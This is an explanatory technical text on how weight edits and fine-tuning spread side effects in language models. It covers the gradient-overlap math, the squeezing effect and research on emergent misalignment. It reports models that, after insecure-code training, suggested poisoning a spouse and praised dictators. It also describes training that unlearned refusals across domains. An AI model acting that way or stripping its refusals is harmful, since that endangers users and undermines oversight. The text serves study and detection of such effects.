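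These differences barely showed when the researchers checked 10,000 edits against facts picked at random. The unedited model got 24.2 per cent of those facts right, and the edited models got between 23.2 and 24.9 per cent, whichever method was used. Most random facts have keys far from the edited one, so they seldom show an edit's side effects.

### One step of training

Fine-tuning adjusts many matrices at once, and nobody chooses a key. Its first-order effect has a simple form all the same. Let $f_u$ be the log-probability of the right answer on a training example $u$, and $f_o$ the log-probability of some answer to another prompt $o$. Their gradients $g_u$ and $g_o$ list how much each quantity would change per unit change in each weight. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta g_u$. Expanding $f_o$ around the starting weights gives

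$$\Delta f_o = \eta\; g_o \cdot g_u + O(\eta^2)$$

The inner product $g_o \cdot g_u$ is the gradient overlap. Training on $u$ makes the answer to $o$ more likely if the overlap is positive and less likely if it is negative. The remainder shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so for small enough steps the overlap accounts for most of the change unless it is close to zero. The matrix of these overlaps for all pairs of inputs is the neural tangent kernel.

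This formula and ROME's have something in common. Within one weight matrix, and for one token of each input, the gradient is the product of two vectors, $b\,k^T$. Here $k$ is the key and $b$ records how the answer would respond to a change in the matrix's output. The overlap then splits into

$$g_o \cdot g_u = (b_o \cdot b_u)\,(k_o \cdot k_u)$$

Two examples affect each other through this matrix only if their keys overlap and their answers depend on the matrix's output in overlapping ways, because the effect is proportional to the product of the two overlaps. The formula for an added spring contains a similar product.

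The remainder can matter when the learning rate is large. For example, suppose a network with two weights has output $\theta_1\theta_2 x$, starts from $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 2$, and takes one gradient step to raise its output for $x = 1$. The output's gradient is (2, 1) for $x = 1$ and (4, 2) for $x = 2$, so the overlap is 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives a rise of 0.1 in the output for $x = 2$, and the true rise is 0.1004. With a learning rate of 0.5, the formula gives 5 and the true rise is 6.

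Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of small steps, and the errors that the first-order approximation leaves at each step can add up. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied when the approximation stays accurate. They added a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. For training with a squared-error loss, they proved an upper limit on the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. The penalty keeps the distance the weights can move bounded, whereas without it the limit on that distance grows in proportion to training time. Even with the penalty, the limit on the difference in outputs still grows with time, and a strong penalty can stop the model from learning the task. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and the paper cites earlier experiments in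 which it was not always close to linear.

### Force analysis

The gradient overlap is a single number for each pair of answers, but a model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, and raising one token's share lowers others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, divides the first-order change into three factors and compares the result to the analysis of forces on an object:

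$$\Delta \log p(x_o) = -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's current probabilities on the training example and the target, and it drives the change. It is large when the model is wrong and vanishes once the model has learned the example. $\mathcal{K}$ is the neural tangent kernel, here a matrix of gradient overlaps between the raw scores (logits) on the two inputs. It determines how strongly the gap on the training example affects the logits on $x_o$. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts the result so that the probabilities on $x_o$ still add up to one.

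Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on a training example, and the first is correct. The force on their scores is then (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). Suppose also that the kernel and learning rate together pass on a tenth of each component to another prompt, where the model's probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The average push on that prompt, weighted by these probabilities, is −0.021, and $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts it from each component. The log-probabilities therefore change by 0.071, −0.009 and 0.001. The first answer's probability rises by about 7 per cent, from 0.1 to 0.107, although this prompt was not in the training data. The third answer's probability rises slightly even though its score was pushed down, because the second answer, which had most of the probability, was pushed down more.

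Ren demonstrates the kernel's role with a network that reads handwritten digits. After a training step on a picture of a 4, the network also gives "4" a higher probability for a picture of a 9, because the two look alike. Its answer for a picture of a 0 hardly changes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to chat models that refuse harmless requests. That analysis covers only the first token of an answer, because each token changes the context for the next.

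Prompts to a language model are often more alike internally than a 4 and a 0. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared the final activations that two models produced for different samples. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other. One of the kernel's two parts is the inner product of these activations. If those inner products are never negative, rewarding a token after one prompt will, through this part, raise the same token more than any other after every prompt. Tomihari offers this as an explanation for why models' answers become less varied after reinforcement learning. The second part depends on how the earlier layers learn, and it can distinguish between prompts better.

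### The squeezing effect

Many fixes try to make a bad answer less likely, and the probability taken from it has to go somewhere. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of answer $b$ by gradient descent, and the step acts directly on the scores $z$. The change in the scores is

$$\Delta z = \eta\,(p - e_b)$$

where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $e_b$ has a one for answer $b$ and zeros elsewhere. Every other answer's score rises in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most likely answer gains most.

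If three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training pushes down the third with $\eta = 1$, their scores change by 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9, and their probabilities become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The third answer becomes less likely, as intended, but so does the second, even though it did not appear in the training data. If the second answer is the correct one, the fix has reduced the chance of a correct output.

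Ren calls this the squeezing effect and uses it to explain why direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, often makes both answers less likely. Lowering the probability of the rejected answer moves probability to whatever output was already most likely, which may be neither of the two. The same would apply to unlearning methods that only lower the probability of an unwanted answer, because they do not specify a replacement.

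The effect is especially troublesome when the rejected answer was already unlikely. In models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to these "easy negatives". DPO is supposed to push less on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but the reduction is often too small and leaves a large, noisy push on the rejected answer. The paper concludes that this remaining push needs regulating and that preference training is not flawed in itself.

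Penalising a wrong answer can also penalise the correct steps in it. Ren describes joint work that found this effect on maths problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The researchers estimated which tokens' penalties were discouraging sound reasoning and removed those penalties, which improved average scores on maths tests.

### Testing forecasts for weight edits

Qin and colleagues proposed using gradient similarity (GradSim) to forecast whether editing one fact will change related facts as it should. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two facts, calculated before the edit. In tests on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, the correlation between GradSim and success reached 0.85.

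GradSim also explained why the edited models mishandled negation. After the DiCaprio edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the original and negated sentences were very similar, so an edit to one carried over to the other.

For facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer. They took this as a sign that the measure applies specifically where knowledge should change. The lack of correlation seriously limits GradSim's use for predicting side effects.

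CLaRE, the method that Baser and colleagues propose, compares activations instead of gradients. For two facts, it takes the residual stream at the last token of each subject and calculates the cosine similarity between the two vectors. It does this at the last of the middle layers that causal tracing identifies as important for facts. Baser and colleagues assembled 11,427 facts from three existing collections and, for each of three models, picked 1,000 pairs, with one fact to edit and another to watch. They edited with five methods and measured the shift in all the output scores for the watched fact and the change in the log-probability of its original answer. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five editing methods.

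| Model | Shift in all scores: CLaRE | Shift in all scores: GradSim | Original answer: CLaRE | Original answer: GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

CLaRE did better in every comparison. It also needs only about 16 kilobytes per fact for Llama 3, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. The rank-one formula may explain why it does better. An edit adds its vector to any input with an overlapping key, which changes the scores whether or not the two facts have similar answers. Gradient similarity also depends on the answers, and it covers all the weights, including the many that the editor does not change.

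These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would work in everyday use. The researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise a correlation. In a separate analysis by layer, the correlation with the shift in Llama 3's scores is only 0.62 to 0.71. CLaRE also predicts the size of a change but not its direction, so a developer can't use it to tell whether an answer will become wrong. Baser and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

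CLaRE is still useful for choosing what to test. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen has a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, about a ninth of the collection. One cluster of closely linked facts in that model covers 397 subjects, and 88 per cent of its links join facts about different subjects.

### Shared wording and crowded neighbourhoods

Keys can be close for superficial reasons. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that models often represent two sentences as similar because they share words, even when their meanings differ. This happened at every depth in the network and was strongest around the middle.

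They then tested whether edits follow the same pattern, using AlphaEdit, an editor designed to leave a sample of other keys undisturbed. For each edit, they wrote two sets of prompts about unrelated facts. The first reused the edit's wording with a different subject, and the second asked about the same facts in very different words. The edit changed the model's top answer for 56.6 per cent of the first set of prompts and 49.3 per cent of the second. The edited answer, or another from the same set of edits, appeared among the 50 most likely tokens for 8.5 per cent of the first set of prompts and 4.3 per cent of the second.

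Shared wording makes side effects more likely, but it accounts for only a small part of them. Nearly half of the prompts with different wording also got a new top answer. Developers will miss many side effects if they test only questions with shared wording, and will somewhat underestimate them if they test only reworded questions.

Side effects also depend on the facts surrounding the edited one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied five editors to GPT-J. On average, 62.5 per cent of the related facts that should have changed did so, but so did 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed the same, such as the nationality of a player whose team had changed. Unwanted changes were more frequent when the facts meant to stay the same had keys close to that of the edited fact, and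 more frequent still when those facts were densely packed together, which was the clearest warning sign.

For the related facts, moderately close keys went with more of the wanted changes, but very close keys could reduce them when the facts needed different new answers, because one matrix can't easily turn nearly identical keys into very different values. The researchers did not vary closeness or density in an experiment, so other differences between facts may explain part of the pattern.

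ROME looks much worse in Huang and colleagues' test than in Meng and colleagues' 2022 test on neighbouring subjects. In the newer test, it altered 65.9 per cent of the facts it should have left alone on GPT-J. In the 2022 test on the same model, the old answer was more likely than the new one for 78.9 per cent of neighbours after the edit, compared with 83.0 per cent before it. The two tests measure different things. Meng and colleagues asked about other subjects and checked only which of the two answers was more likely, while Huang and colleagues counted any change of answer and included facts about the edited subject itself, where the key is almost the same as for the edited fact.

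An editor could require that a neighbour's value stay exactly as it was, but then the edit has less to work with. If $Dk = 0$, only the part of $k_*$ perpendicular to $k$ can carry the change. Let $d$ be the cosine similarity of the two keys and $B$ the most by which $D$ can stretch any vector. Then

$$\|Dk_*\| \le B\,\|k_*\|\sqrt{1 - d^2}$$

With a similarity of 0.6, the square root is 0.8, so $D$ must be at least 1.25 times as large to make the same edit. With a similarity of 0.99, it must be about seven times as large. A larger change to the matrix can do more harm to unprotected keys.

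### A forecast for fine-tuning

Forecasts are harder to test for fine-tuning, because the weights keep changing for hundreds of steps after the measurement. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports such a test on one model with 14 billion weights. The training sets included insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. For prompts unrelated to code, the study tracked the log-probability of a harmful answer minus that of a harmless one.

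The forecast uses the first step of Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. On that step, Adam in effect keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount. The predicted change for a prompt is the inner product of this step with the gradient of the prompt's margin. The study then fine-tuned the model and measured the margins again at six points up to step 375. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.77 to 0.80, and the relation between them was nearly the same at step 20 as at step 375.

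Most of this success had little to do with the training task. Across groups of prompts, the forecasts for insecure code and for the teaching version had a correlation of 0.99, and the difference between them was about 7 per cent of the size of what they shared. A first training step on ordinary, harmless chat pointed slightly more towards the harmful answers than a step on insecure code did, and a step on text in which the prompts no longer matched the answers pointed towards them even more strongly. The forecast mainly identifies prompts whose answers are easily changed by any training. This helps developers decide which behaviours to watch, but they could not have used it to tell which of the two training sets was dangerous.

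### Where the likeness to structures fails

The formulas for models resemble those for vibrating structures but are less well justified, because engineers can usually treat a structure as linear, while language models are nonlinear. A 60 per cent leak in one layer doesn't necessarily change the answer by 60 per cent, because later layers rescale the vector and apply nonlinear functions, and the model then picks one token. A leak may have no visible effect until it passes a threshold, and then replace the answer completely. Two fixes that are harmless separately may cross that threshold together.

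Training also changes the paths. In the two-weight network above, the overlap between the two inputs was 10 before training. After the single step with a learning rate of 0.5, the weights are 2 and 2.5 and the overlap is 20.5, so a second step of the same kind would have about twice the side effect of the first. Ren's longer-range explanations need only the ranking of overlaps between examples to stay roughly stable, and the digit network is the simplest case in which he checks this. The steady forecast from step 20 to step 375 suggests that the paths in that fine-tune did not change much either, but other models and longer training may behave differently.

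The third difference is that the side effects of edits are not generally symmetric. In an ordinary passive structure, a force at point $i$ moves point $j$ exactly as much as the same force at $j$ would move $i$. Gradient overlap has the same symmetry under plain gradient descent, because $g_o \cdot g_u = g_u \cdot g_o$. But with the correlated keys from the first example, an edit to $(1, 0)$ leaks 12 per cent to $(0.6, 0.8)$, while an edit to $(0.6, 0.8)$ leaks 28 per cent to $(1, 0)$.

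The symmetry also disappears in training when the optimiser rescales gradients. Suppose the log-probabilities for two examples, $u$ and $o$, have gradients $g_u = (4, 1)$ and $g_o = (-1, 3)$. Their overlap is −1, so under plain gradient descent training on either example makes the other's answer slightly less likely. Adam's first step on $u$ moves both weights up by $\eta$, which raises the log-probability for $o$ by $\eta(-1 + 3) = 2\eta$. Its first step on $o$ moves the first weight down and the second up by the same amount, which lowers the log-probability for $u$ by $\eta(4 - 1) = 3\eta$. A developer who has found that safety training leaves coding ability intact therefore still has to test how training on code affects safety.

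## How narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour

The model that praised dictators after training on insecure code came from an experiment in early 2025 by Jan Betley, a researcher at the non-profit Truthful AI, and colleagues. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 simple coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o for help with a tiresome husband, it suggested putting antifreeze in his muffins.

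Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the team had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. The fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100. It then rated its own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values, at 40, which led the team to ask it broader questions. They called the result emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a survey failed to predict it.

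*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the model gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions the researchers had selected, but in 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

### What the controls rule out

In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Truthful AI founder Evans (2025) described three comparison models. One was fine-tuned on secure code and showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Another was a jailbroken model, trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model, by contrast, still refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones.

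The most informative control used almost the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. The model trained on this data showed essentially no misalignment. Since both models learned to write nearly identical code, the code alone cannot explain the difference. Whether a flawed answer is helpful or harmful depends on whether the user asked for the flaw, so finding the source of a side effect requires examining each training answer together with its prompt.

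An early replication, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposed that fine-tuning had only undone the training that makes a chat model polite and impartial. The continued refusals count against this, as does Evans's finding that base models, which never had that training, also become misaligned when trained on insecure code.

### Why training settles on the broad change

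Evans suggested that a helpful assistant is unlikely to write insecure code and a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step on such code makes the assistant slightly more malicious. A model that was malicious only on coding questions would fit the data equally well, but every training example shows bad behaviour, so nothing in the data trains the model to stay well behaved elsewhere. This explains why a broad change is possible, but not why training produces it instead of a narrow one.

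In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model that was misaligned in only one domain. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model answered about 60 per cent of medical questions badly and gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40 per cent of the time. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model either became broadly misaligned or failed to learn the medical task well.

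They succeeded by penalising changes elsewhere. The training minimised

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{KL}$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on the bad advice and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original model's. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The model was therefore able to learn the narrow behaviour, although ordinary training did not lead to it.

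The researchers then compared the efficiency and stability of the two solutions. To measure efficiency, they scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change to the weights. To measure stability, they added noise at right angles to the learned change, and the narrow solution degraded faster. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned.

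A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose every prompt contains a feature of strength 2 that represents the speaker, and medical prompts also contain a medical feature of strength 1. A medical prompt is then (2, 1) and any other prompt is (2, 0). Training has to find weights $w$ that raise the score of a bad answer by 1 on medical prompts. The smallest solution is $w$ = (0.4, 0.2), which has length 0.45 and also raises the score by 0.8 on every other prompt. To leave other prompts alone, the first weight must be zero, so $w$ = (0, 1), which is 2.2 times as long. The weights have to be larger because the two inputs overlap, and only the feature they don't share can change one score without changing the other. The same kind of overlap makes it harder to shield a neighbouring fact from a weight edit.

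If we add noise at right angles to each solution, with a tenth of the solution's length, and shrink the solution slightly to keep the total length the same, the broad solution's effect on medical prompts falls by half a per cent, while the narrow solution's effect changes by about a fifth. Further training without a penalty moves $w$ along (2, 1), which adds 4 units to the score on other prompts for every 5 on medical ones.

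The outcome depends on the strength of the shared feature. If that strength were 0.5 instead of 2, the smallest solution would raise the score on other prompts by only 0.2. Soligo and colleagues found that, for a given size, the general solution changes the model's predictions on pre-training text more than the narrow one. This suggests that the general solution uses something already influential in the model, but they ran no pre-training experiments to find out how that arose. They also caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they have not tested them as forecasts.

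Changing how the model learns doesn't seem to help much. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. They looked for runs in which the model learned the task at least as well but with less damage to its behaviour elsewhere. In tests with 200 or more questions, the best improvement was about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

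### Evidence about the speaker, or a by-product

There are two main accounts of why the change is broad. In the first, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* calls inference, the training data are evidence about who is speaking. For example, someone who gives a beginner flawed code without a warning is probably careless or malicious. The model already represents the kind of speaker it is portraying and uses that representation on every subject, so updating it changes answers everywhere. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced internal features that can cause or reverse misalignment to pre-training documents, many of them stories about villains.

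In the second account, accumulation, broad misbehaviour is a by-product of optimisation. Training moves the weights in directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviours. On this account, the misbehaviour can spread even if the model has no representation of the speaker.

The accounts lead to different predictions. If the model is inferring a speaker's character from the training data, the link between the task and broad misbehaviour should exist before training, and blocking the representation of the speaker should prevent the misbehaviour. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects should make the misbehaviour worse, since a person who is reckless about medicine, money, sport and code gives stronger evidence of bad character than someone reckless about only one of them. If breadth is only a by-product, the link should develop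 during training, the misbehaviour should still be able to arise through other representations when one is blocked, and spreading the data should weaken it.

The educational-code control supports the inference explanation, because the request changes what the code implies about its author. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* did not replicate the control's result in a 14-billion-weight model. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those fine-tuned on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The expected difference appeared only in the gradients, where it was small. Blocking a set of persona directions during training prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

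The same study tested the third prediction by dividing a fixed total of about 230,000 tokens of bad data among four subjects. It compared the resulting model with the sum of four adapters, each trained on one subject. The jointly trained model's log-probability for misaligned answers rose by 12.6 more than the combined adapters' did, which supports the inference explanation. But the comparison reversed when the study also counted the change in the aligned answers. Harmless data on four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115, compared with 128 for the bad data, so about nine-tenths of the increase was not due to the data being bad. When the models generated answers, the bad mixture produced misalignment 26.9 per cent of the time and the harmless one 1.0 per cent, but the bad mixture was not reliably worse than bad data on a single subject.

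The evidence therefore suggests that the larger part of the misbehaviour is a general drift, which accumulation can explain, and that a smaller part depends on what the data imply. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mixture when training on real answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated caused some too. The prediction about timing is also less decisive than it looks, because gradients can overlap before training whether or not the model represents a speaker.

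### Removing refusals in one domain

Developers seldom train a model on bad advice deliberately, but they may want it to stop refusing certain requests. A company that tests network security, for example, may need answers about attacks. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, made this kind of change to two models with about 7 billion weights each. They collected each model's own refusals in one domain and trained it to make those refusals less likely. This method needs no examples of harmful answers, unlike ordinary fine-tuning for the same purpose.

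The method, negative preference optimisation, reduces its push as it succeeds. If $\rho$ is a refusal's current probability divided by its original probability, differentiating the loss gives a push on the refusal's log-probability of

$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. The push starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it has dropped to 0.18 by the time the refusal is a tenth as likely as before. This should limit the squeezing effect.

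The table shows the percentage of test prompts that one of the models, Mistral 7B, refused. The last column shows the results when the researchers also trained the model on refusals from the other domains and on some harmless examples.

| Domain | Original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Safety refusals removed, others reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
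| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

Training Mistral to stop refusing safety prompts cut its refusals by about 57 percentage points in that domain, and by the same amount in cybersecurity and bias. Removing its cybersecurity refusals cut safety refusals by 30 points but hardly affected bias refusals. Qwen 2.5 also lost most of its cybersecurity refusals and many of its bias refusals when its safety refusals were removed. A general knowledge test would not have revealed these losses, because Mistral's score fell by only about one point. Reinforcing refusals in the other domains fully restored them in cybersecurity but only partly in bias.

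Mushtaq and colleagues also compared the domains' activations before unlearning. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations on safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with the activations of every other domain. This matches how far the effects of unlearning spread in each case, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

They call the result emergent misalignment, although they measured lost refusals, not malice. Betley's insecure-code model lost few of its refusals, so the two effects may have different mechanisms. The loss of refusals about bias is a clearer case of a distant side effect than the loss of refusals about "safety", a broad category with obvious links to cybersecurity.

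### Forecasting which answers will change

A prompt's similarity to the training prompts, measured before fine-tuning, also partly predicts where emergent misalignment will appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and training sets. For each, they averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures come from the best-performing layer and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

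Zhang and colleagues used a regression to predict each test question's alignment score after fine-tuning from the activations the question produced beforehand. The regression explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. The rest presumably depends partly on the training data, since different training sets affect different questions.

Li and colleagues argue that their results rule out a general evil persona. Models instructed to be evil gave more harmful answers on average than models fine-tuned on insecure code, but the harmfulness of their answers had no consistent relation to distance. Changing the format of the training data, by rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. A persona that affected every prompt equally would not produce these patterns, but one that some prompts activate more strongly than others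 still could. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests whether coding contexts have this effect.

### Disputes over the measurements

Researchers usually have a second language model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and is reasonably coherent. Judges may use only a few round numbers, so a small change to this rule can greatly change the misalignment rate. If 4 answers in 100 score below 30 and another 6 score exactly 30, the rate is 4 per cent, or 10 per cent if 30 counts as misaligned. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored the same answers with different judges and rules and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

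Odd but harmless training data can produce misalignment rates in the same range. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of 6 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without a suitable control. Betley and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on secure code as a control, but many later studies lack a comparable baseline.

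Minor features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the model could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

Another objection is that fine-tuning may damage a model's abilities. A model that has forgotten some medicine can give dangerous advice without any change in its general disposition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark, EMERGE, that measures capability, coherence and refusals separately from eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. It covers eight models and 13 training sets and leaves out test questions on the training subject. If a misbehaviour's rate goes from $r$ to $r'$, its shift is

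$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so a rise from 60 to 80 per cent counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase.

Ministral 3 14B had the largest average shift, 0.57, but also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Lost capability doesn't explain the whole effect, because Llama 3.3 70B lost only 1.7 points and still shifted by 0.31, and models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely shifted.

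The two newest models shifted least on average, Gemma 4 31B by 0.08 and Qwen3.8 27B by 0.001, though Gemma shifted by 0.43 in deception. Newer models may be more resistant, but Qwen's result may also reflect its unusual architecture, which let the adapters change the attention component in only 16 of its 64 layers. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not tell how much the results vary between runs.

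EMERGE also shows that the original eight questions are a fair guide to the overall size of the shift but a poor guide to which kinds of misbehaviour it involves. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, scores on those questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. Yet among pairs of models with identical scores, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code, the training set that started this research, scored zero on average on the eight questions, but their discrimination score shifted by 0.18.

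## Step 1: Measure what the fix changed

A source-path analysis starts by comparing the model before and after the fix, on enough behaviours to find changes that nobody expected. A developer can do this in four stages:

1. Keep an untouched copy of the original model as the baseline.
2. Choose receivers, some close to the target of the fix and some far from it.
3. Run both models on the same prompts with the same settings.
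4. Work out which differences are too large to be chance.

Choosing receivers is the hardest part, since distant side effects can appear anywhere.

### The baseline and its settings

A baseline includes the system prompt, the randomness in sampling and the amount of reasoning before an answer, as well as the weights, because all of these can change what a model writes. If the model runs on another company's server, the developer also needs to record the exact version, since providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

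*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a side effect that appeared only when the model's reasoning was switched off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. One set of questions tested whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning on, the model behaved about as well as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the well-behaved answer 30 percentage points less often than that version. A developer who tested only with reasoning on, the default setting, would have missed the side effect.

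The version trained on correct advice is a second reference, needed because harmless fine-tuning can also change behaviour. The original Qwen refused 87 per cent of harmful requests. After training on correct advice it refused 79 per cent, and after training on entirely harmful advice 62 per cent. Fine-tuning of any kind may therefore account for 8 points of the 25-point drop, which would all be blamed on the harmful advice if only the first and last figures were compared. With only 35 requests in the test, those 8 points could also be noise. For a weight edit, a suitable control could be a similarly sized edit to an unrelated fact.

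### How much two runs differ by chance

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so even an unchanged model will score slightly differently each time. The simplest way to measure this variation is to test the same model twice. Kaplan ran the resource questions twice on each of 40 combinations of model and settings. In 2 of the 40 comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, although nothing had changed. We should expect about two such results, because about one in 20 of these intervals misses the true value.

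In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) divides the variance of a model's score $A$ into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(A) = \text{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big(\text{Var}[A \mid x]\big)$$

The first part, data noise, comes from which questions $x$ happen to be in the test. The second, prediction noise, comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Asking every question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the prediction noise. Giving both models the same questions reduces the data noise in the comparison, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

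Suppose the original model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly and the fixed model answers 90 of 200 correctly. If each model had been given different questions, the standard error of the difference would be 5 points, as large as the difference. If both were given the same questions, and the fixed model lost 12 correct answers and gained 2, the standard error would be 1.8 points, and the 5-point drop would be 2.7 standard errors.

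Wang gives figures for models that solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a coding test. Without pairing or averaging, two such models have to differ by 11 points for the result to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Either technique alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one. Kaplan's test had 30 questions in six wordings each, and the analysis counts these 180 versions as 30 independent items because answers to different wordings of a question tend to agree. The smallest change that a test will detect four times out of five is 2.8 standard errors. On the resource questions, this was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and settings, and halving it would take four times as many questions. A better judge would have helped little, since the judge caused at most 16 per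 cent of the variation.

A report of "no change" therefore needs to state the smallest change the test could reliably detect. Kaplan's test of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, so if a fix removed one refusal in ten, the test would probably miss it.

### Questions graded by distance

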